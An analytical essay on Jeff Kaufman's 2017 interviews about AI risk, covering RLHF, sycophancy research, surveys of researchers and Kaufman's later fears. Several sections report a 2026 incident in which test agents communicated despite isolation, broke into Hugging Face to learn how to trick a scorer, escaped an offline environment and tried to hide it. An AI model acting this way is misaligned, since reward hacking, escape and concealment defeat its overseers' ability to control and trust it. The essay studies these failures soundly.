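This is good evidence against the strong form of Littman's assumption. In June 2017 nobody doing experiments on simulated robots knew what the leading AI systems of 2022 would look like, yet the method still worked on them. But this is a hand-picked success, and a fair test would also count the safety ideas from 2017 that led to nothing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that improving existing systems did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but they thought the feedback from real use was worth that disadvantage. Amodei's worry about underinvestment looks weaker here, because a method that makes products so much better has little need for charitable funding.

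### What the method gets wrong

Developers still rely on the approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the stage that follows a language model's initial training. There are now many variants. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers some in which another AI provides the feedback and others that learn directly from the preferences. Good human comparisons remain slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

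A more serious limitation is that a model can learn to please people instead of helping them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens when a user states a false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *r* is the learned reward and β is how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more reward than correcting it. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 40%, and with β at 2, to about 65%. A model that never agreed would not change. The training amplifies an existing tendency because the people who compared the answers rewarded it.

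To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so this selection made models more truthful in most cases.

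Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever the model endorses a false belief. They proved that the right penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse while changing the model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training, and the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two answers loses too much of what people care about. That argument doesn't rule out a penalty that draws on other information.

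*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping* lists another known problem with RLHF, overoptimisation, in which a model exploits the blind spots of the reward model. The endless rallies in Pong, from the 2017 experiments, were an early case of a system exploiting an incomplete reward. Those experiments thus gave researchers a usable method and showed them one way it would fail. That supports Amodei's view that early practice is worth having, although the problem persists.

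### What if current techniques were enough?

Kaufman suspected that the real disagreement between Littman and people like Amodei was about Prosaic AGI, so he asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering. This was so far from what Littman believed that he struggled to imagine it. He thought that even then he probably wouldn't put "loss of control" among the most urgent issues, but he was very unsure.

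If that guess was right, Littman would have had some reason besides the distance of AGI for ranking loss of control low, perhaps that other harms seemed more pressing or that people would keep machines in check. Kaufman records no such reason, and the answer was too tentative to reveal one. The supposition has since become much easier to imagine.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick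 it into passing them, and less at stealing the answers. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident closely resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, using the example of a robot that covers up a mess. The agents were taking a test, so the score was not a training reward, but they pursued it in much the same way. The 2016 description still applied to systems unlike any that existed then, but ten years of research had not produced a solution that prevented this incident.

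It is less clear that people lost control, in the sense of being unable to correct or stop the agents. OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it can't have tried and failed to stop it. This was an alarming failure of oversight, and it would make loss of control more likely with more capable systems. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarised the findings under the same title, reported that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

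The investigation concentrated on a single week and did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a later compromise of the company's own systems. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. Even a complete account would not show whether Littman's guess was right, because he was ranking loss of control against every other problem AI might cause. But hundreds of agents attacked another company unnoticed, which makes it hard to rank loss of control far down the list.

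## How did Kaufman weigh Littman's view?

On 10 July, the day after he posted the Littman notes, Kaufman sorted the opinions he had come across into three main views:

- *Too soon.* AGI is so far away that nobody can tell what it will be like or make progress on its safety now. *Concrete Problems* describes good machine learning research, but the research has no extra value for the long term.
- *Work on current systems.* AGI may come soon from systems like today's, so people should make those systems more robust, easier to understand and better aligned with what we want. Or AGI is further off, but much of what people learn from current systems will carry over.
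- *Theory first.* Safety needs the kind of foundation MIRI was trying to build, a theory that lets people prove a system is aligned.

The "too soon" view matches Littman's on almost every point. Kaufman thought most machine learning researchers held it, as did a high fraction of people who apply machine learning in their jobs. He found the "current systems" view mainly among people working on AGI, and thought the "theory first" view was relatively popular among effective altruists.

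He thought three questions divided these groups: whether AGI will look like what we have now, whether a theory can advance without constant testing in real systems, and whether safety requires proof. Littman had answered no to the first two, and the notes don't include his opinion on proof. Kaufman also suspected that effective altruists were more comfortable with long shots, such as work with a 15% chance of being very valuable. If so, two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to do the work.

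### Did most researchers agree with Littman?

Kaufman's "most" was an impression, but it can be compared with a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which got 352 responses from the 1,634 researchers it surveyed from major AI conferences. The respondents read a version of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may pursue the wrong goals, and 70% called it at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable, or much less valuable, than working on other problems in the field. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, interpreted the results to mean that researchers found the danger plausible but didn't see much point in working on it yet. Littman told Kaufman roughly the same thing.

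The 63% is weaker support than it looks, because someone who thought safety work was worthwhile, but a bit less so than computer vision, would also have answered "less valuable". Only 22% chose "much less valuable", which is closer to Littman's position. 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 11% wanted it to have less. The figures also don't show respondents' reasons. Alexander wondered whether some had accepted the premises but not acted on them, because acting would be a lot of work and make them look weird. So Kaufman was probably right that most researchers ranked the work low, but it is unclear how many did so for Littman's reason.

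Kaufman didn't put much weight on surveys of when AGI would arrive, because he thought people answered them without thinking very hard. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave him grounds for doubt. They asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the date for a 50% chance was 2062. When they asked about every occupation instead, it was 2139. Respondents also expected, on average, that AI would take nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematical research, but it was doing so within ten.

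Grace has led the survey three more times, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts, her research organisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority. That was a change from 2016, when slightly under half said so. But researchers can want society to give this work more priority and still think their own field has better problems to work on, so the result doesn't show how many had given up Littman's view.

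### A guess about technical distance

Kaufman had noticed that machine learning researchers who thought AGI was close generally took the risk seriously, and that many of them worked on it. This suggested a simple explanation for the whole dispute. Kaufman (2017), in *Technical Distance to AGI*, proposed on 11 July that the largest part of the disagreement might be over how likely we were to get AGI soon from systems much like the existing ones. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would accept two statements, though he hadn't yet asked any of them:

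- If current systems had a 10% chance of getting us to AGI within ten years, the questions in *Concrete Problems* would be very important for safety.
- If the chance were below 1%, those questions would still be interesting and useful today, but not important from an altruistic point of view.

Suppose three researchers put the chance at 10%, 3% and 0.5%. On Kaufman's guess, the first should want people to work on *Concrete Problems* for the sake of safety, and the third should see it as ordinary research. His guess doesn't cover the researcher at 3%. If the importance of the work rises in proportion to the chance, this researcher should value it six times as much as the third does and about a third as much as the first. Whether that is enough to want the work done for safety depends on where the cut-off lies between 1% and 10%, and two people who both say 3% could put it in different places.

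The guess also leaves out people who think AGI is far off but expect today's lessons to carry over, whom Kaufman had included in the "current systems" view only a day earlier. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that current systems lead to AGI within ten years, and count the value of the work in that case as 1. Let *t* be the average fraction of this value that survives in every other case. The expected value of the work is then

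*p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

If nothing carries over, *t* is zero and the researchers' estimates differ by a factor of twenty. If *t* is 5%, a number chosen only for illustration, they differ by less than a factor of three:

| Chance of AGI from current systems within ten years | What Kaufman's guess implies | Expected value if *t* = 0 | Expected value if *t* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very important for safety | 0.10 | 0.145 |
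| 3% | No answer | 0.03 | 0.079 |
| 0.5% | Useful today, not altruistically important | 0.005 | 0.055 |

A researcher who sets *p* at 0.5% and expects a little of the work to carry over therefore has more reason to do it than one who sets *p* at 3% and expects none of it to carry over. Littman's claim that we know nothing about what AGI would look like amounts to setting *t* near zero, and his argument depends on that at least as much as on a low *p*.

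Kaufman planned to write back to everyone he had talked to, asking whether the two statements captured their views, what chance they gave and why. A week later, he wrote that he had hypothesised "incorrectly". He didn't explain the error, but pointed readers to comments by Jacob, Paul and Dario (presumably Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whom he thanked in September). Neither that update nor his conclusion gives anyone's probability, so it isn't clear whether researchers rejected his two thresholds or accepted them and disagreed about something else.

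### Two more sceptics

Kaufman published notes on two other conversations with people who doubted that long-term safety work was worth doing yet. Of the two, Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, was closest to Littman in his views. Wiedenbeck thought that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that nobody could work on it productively yet (Kaufman, 2017, *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*). He had looked at *Concrete Problems* and the paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, and considered both good machine learning but very unlikely to make AGI safer.

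Wiedenbeck gave a more specific reason than Littman had. Much of the work on learning from people assumes that they have a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and that they choose the outcome with the highest score. Economists use utility functions because they make the mathematics manageable, but Wiedenbeck thought they described real human behaviour badly. He said that fitting one to people's choices might solve some problems nicely but was very unlikely to lead to AGI.

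This is a good criticism of the model of people, and later problems with sycophancy partly support it. It is a less convincing reason to expect AGI to look different, because a crude model of human preferences can still be good enough to train a very capable system, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. When Kaufman pressed Wiedenbeck on why AGI would be built so differently, they "couldn't make progress there". Wiedenbeck expected answers to deep questions about intelligence to lead to very different systems, in which deep learning, if used at all, would more likely handle particular problems than be a critical component. In Littman's notes, the explanation stops at about the same point, with deep conceptual issues that nobody names.

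The other sceptic disagreed with both professors about what limited AI progress. This researcher worked at a major industry lab and asked Kaufman to withhold their name, employer and gender. In Kaufman (2017), *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, they describe progress as almost entirely limited by hardware and data. They thought that if the field had had 2017's hardware and data in the mid-1950s, it would have reached roughly its 2017 state within ten to twenty years. They gave the example of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a neural network. Researchers knew how to train networks with many layers decades before they had enough computing power to do anything useful with them.

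This researcher saw no sense in trying to influence where the field would go more than a few years ahead, though you might expect someone who thinks ideas are not the bottleneck to favour early safety work. They argued that if people neglect an area, faster hardware will soon make its problems easier, and newcomers will find plenty of quick wins and catch up. This is an objection to differential progress, the strategy of speeding up the parts of AI research that make systems safer relative to the rest. On this view, early safety work would mostly bring forward results that were coming anyway.

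Kaufman thought Littman and Amodei differed over what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. If Amodei was right that promising directions far outnumbered researchers, a neglected area could stay neglected however good the hardware got. Kaufman also noticed that if neglected areas do catch up, then the further away AGI is technically, the more time they have to do so and the less an early push achieves.

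The catch-up argument assumes that the neglected area will have enough time, but Littman's own account of AlphaGo suggests it may not. People had thought Go was ten years away, but it was done within a couple of years because a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before. A company could do the same for AI in general, which would leave safety research less time to catch up.

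The conversation also changes how much weight the sceptics' agreement deserves. Littman thought nobody could do useful safety work yet because too many ideas were missing. The industry researcher thought a lack of ideas was hardly the constraint, but still saw little point in trying to steer the field. A survey would probably count both as placing a low value on current safety work, even though the industry researcher rejects the premise of Littman's argument. A large majority of sceptics in a survey therefore would not show that most researchers accept Littman's reasoning.

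### The conclusion in September

In his conclusion, posted on 15 September, Kaufman wrote that he was not convinced either that AI risk should be a high priority or that it shouldn't. He noted that highly qualified researchers disagreed enormously about how capable the systems were, how capable they would soon be and how anyone could influence their development. He thought people could come to understand these questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

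Kaufman used Littman's argument once, when he repeated the complaint about untested deductions as a criticism of theory. He agreed with it, though mostly for his own reasons. His experience with academic computer science papers had left him very sceptical that theory could advance an engineering field, except by consolidating what people already knew.

He also agreed that AGI was still pretty far away, in both time and technical work, but he did not draw Littman's conclusion from this. He wrote that if AGI were close, work on understanding and controlling current systems would be directly relevant. If it were far off, the case would be "more complex and somewhat weaker", and he went through four arguments that might still support it.

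Kaufman was least persuaded by the argument that early work lays the groundwork for later work. Early work might do that, but safety research also gets easier as the rest of AI advances, and people who wait are less likely to work on something that turns out not to apply. From talking to researchers, he leaned towards thinking the advantages of waiting were greater. This is a milder form of Littman's point, since it means early research is less efficient rather than useless.

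Kaufman was more impressed by the value of building a field of safety research. If safety became extremely important one day, it would help to already have researchers who knew how to do the work well, and for the work to be seen as a reasonable academic career. Building a field would normally take a lot of resources, but making current systems safer was generally good machine learning anyway. He thought most of the value of safety work at the time came from field building.

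He had a closely related fear of a split, in which machine learning researchers would come to see safety as something that people like them don't do. In July he had read the Open Philanthropy Project's notes on the early growth of fields, including cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. He concluded from them that if enthusiasts heavily popularise a field before it has had scientific success, scientists in neighbouring fields turn against it. The new field then loses the people who could do its technical work, and others start to avoid anything close to it. He thought superintelligence risk was close to this outcome but might still avoid it.

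Kaufman had seen some of the hostility himself. One researcher told him that a page Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2003, on how to become a programmer of self-improving AI, was clearly the work of a crank. The researcher also disliked everything they associated with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Kaufman (2017) admitted that he had at first taken the page for a parody. When he asked Yudkowsky about it, Yudkowsky compared the page to an old scientific paper that he wouldn't retract, even though he would no longer stand by its conclusions.

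These two arguments largely avoid Littman's objection. Littman doubted that today's results would apply to AGI, but Kaufman was counting on the researchers, who can move to a new problem if the old one turns out to be the wrong one. His case still depended on something carrying over, but that could be skill, judgment and professional respectability, which are much more likely to carry over than any particular algorithm.

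Kaufman's remaining argument was that forecasting is hard. Systems might go from clearly not very capable to extremely capable with little warning, so it was always worth having some people work on safety. He gave this argument only one sentence, but it now looks stronger than his other arguments. The surveyed researchers' error about mathematics is the kind of surprise he had in mind, and anyone waiting for safety research to become easier would have had about forty years less than those researchers expected.

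In the end Kaufman favoured slow, consistent growth of the field, with the people best suited to the work going into it. This was reasonable given how far away he believed AGI to be. It was also a compromise, and he gave no number, saying he found it hard to get a sense of how many people would be good.

### How much could the interviews show?

Interviews were a sensible way to find out why people disagreed, but they could not reliably show how many people were on each side. Kaufman relied on people who would talk to him, some of whom he already knew. The industry researcher was a friend he had met outside effective altruism, which he said made the conversation more like drawing a sample from researchers as a whole. That removed one obvious bias, but the researcher was still only one person, and a friend. Readers also cannot tell what the withheld conversations would have added.

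His lack of expertise mattered more. Wiedenbeck and Littman both told him that deep conceptual problems remained, and he had no independent way to judge whether they were right. Amodei, who had comparable credentials, took seriously the possibility that scaling and extending existing methods would be enough. Kaufman could report this disagreement accurately, but more interviews like these would probably have turned up more disagreement. He suggested bringing together people with different views, because they might come to understand each other faster than he could understand them by going back and forth.

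Kaufman was also tired of the project. By 18 July he thought he was reaching diminishing returns, and he had found he didn't like doing this kind of thinking full time and mostly alone. To his credit, he published his main hypothesis before testing it, asked for criticism, and said within a week that it was wrong. But he never published a replacement, so his conclusion does more to describe the disagreement than to explain it.

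### What Kaufman thinks now

Kaufman's index of AI risk posts lists none between the September conclusion and November 2024. He has since revisited the project in *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project*, and on 5 December 2026 he described his current fears in *Why I'm Scared About AI*. In 2017 he thought AGI was pretty far off, but he now writes that "we may have very little time left to influence the future". He compares the AI companies to people who have strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane and are accelerating towards the edge of a canyon. He writes that they might finish it in time, but that "we must hit the brakes".

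Kaufman (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, collected the scenarios people had given him, including a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips and a cancer drug with a hidden timer that kills everyone who has taken it. He had never seen one that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen". He thought this put critics off, because every story left them asking why anyone would build such a thing or fail to stop it. More recently he has said that one scenario seems pretty plausible: someone asks a language model how to kill everyone, and it walks them through creating a pandemic. This differs from the danger he discussed with Littman because it requires a murderous person and a helpful machine, but no loss of control.

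The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to the original worry. Kaufman acknowledges that it stayed within computers and that nobody was hurt, but he is scared by what it revealed about the state of alignment and how careful the developers were. He notes that the agents broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and tried to hide what they had done.

Kaufman is also concerned about the companies again, a subject he had dropped after talking to Amodei in 2017. He now complains that they are rushing to build machines smarter than all of humanity combined without knowing how to control them. Growing a research field slowly would do little about that, so he now wants the companies themselves to slow down. But he still argues from what real systems have done, an approach he and Littman agreed on in 2017.
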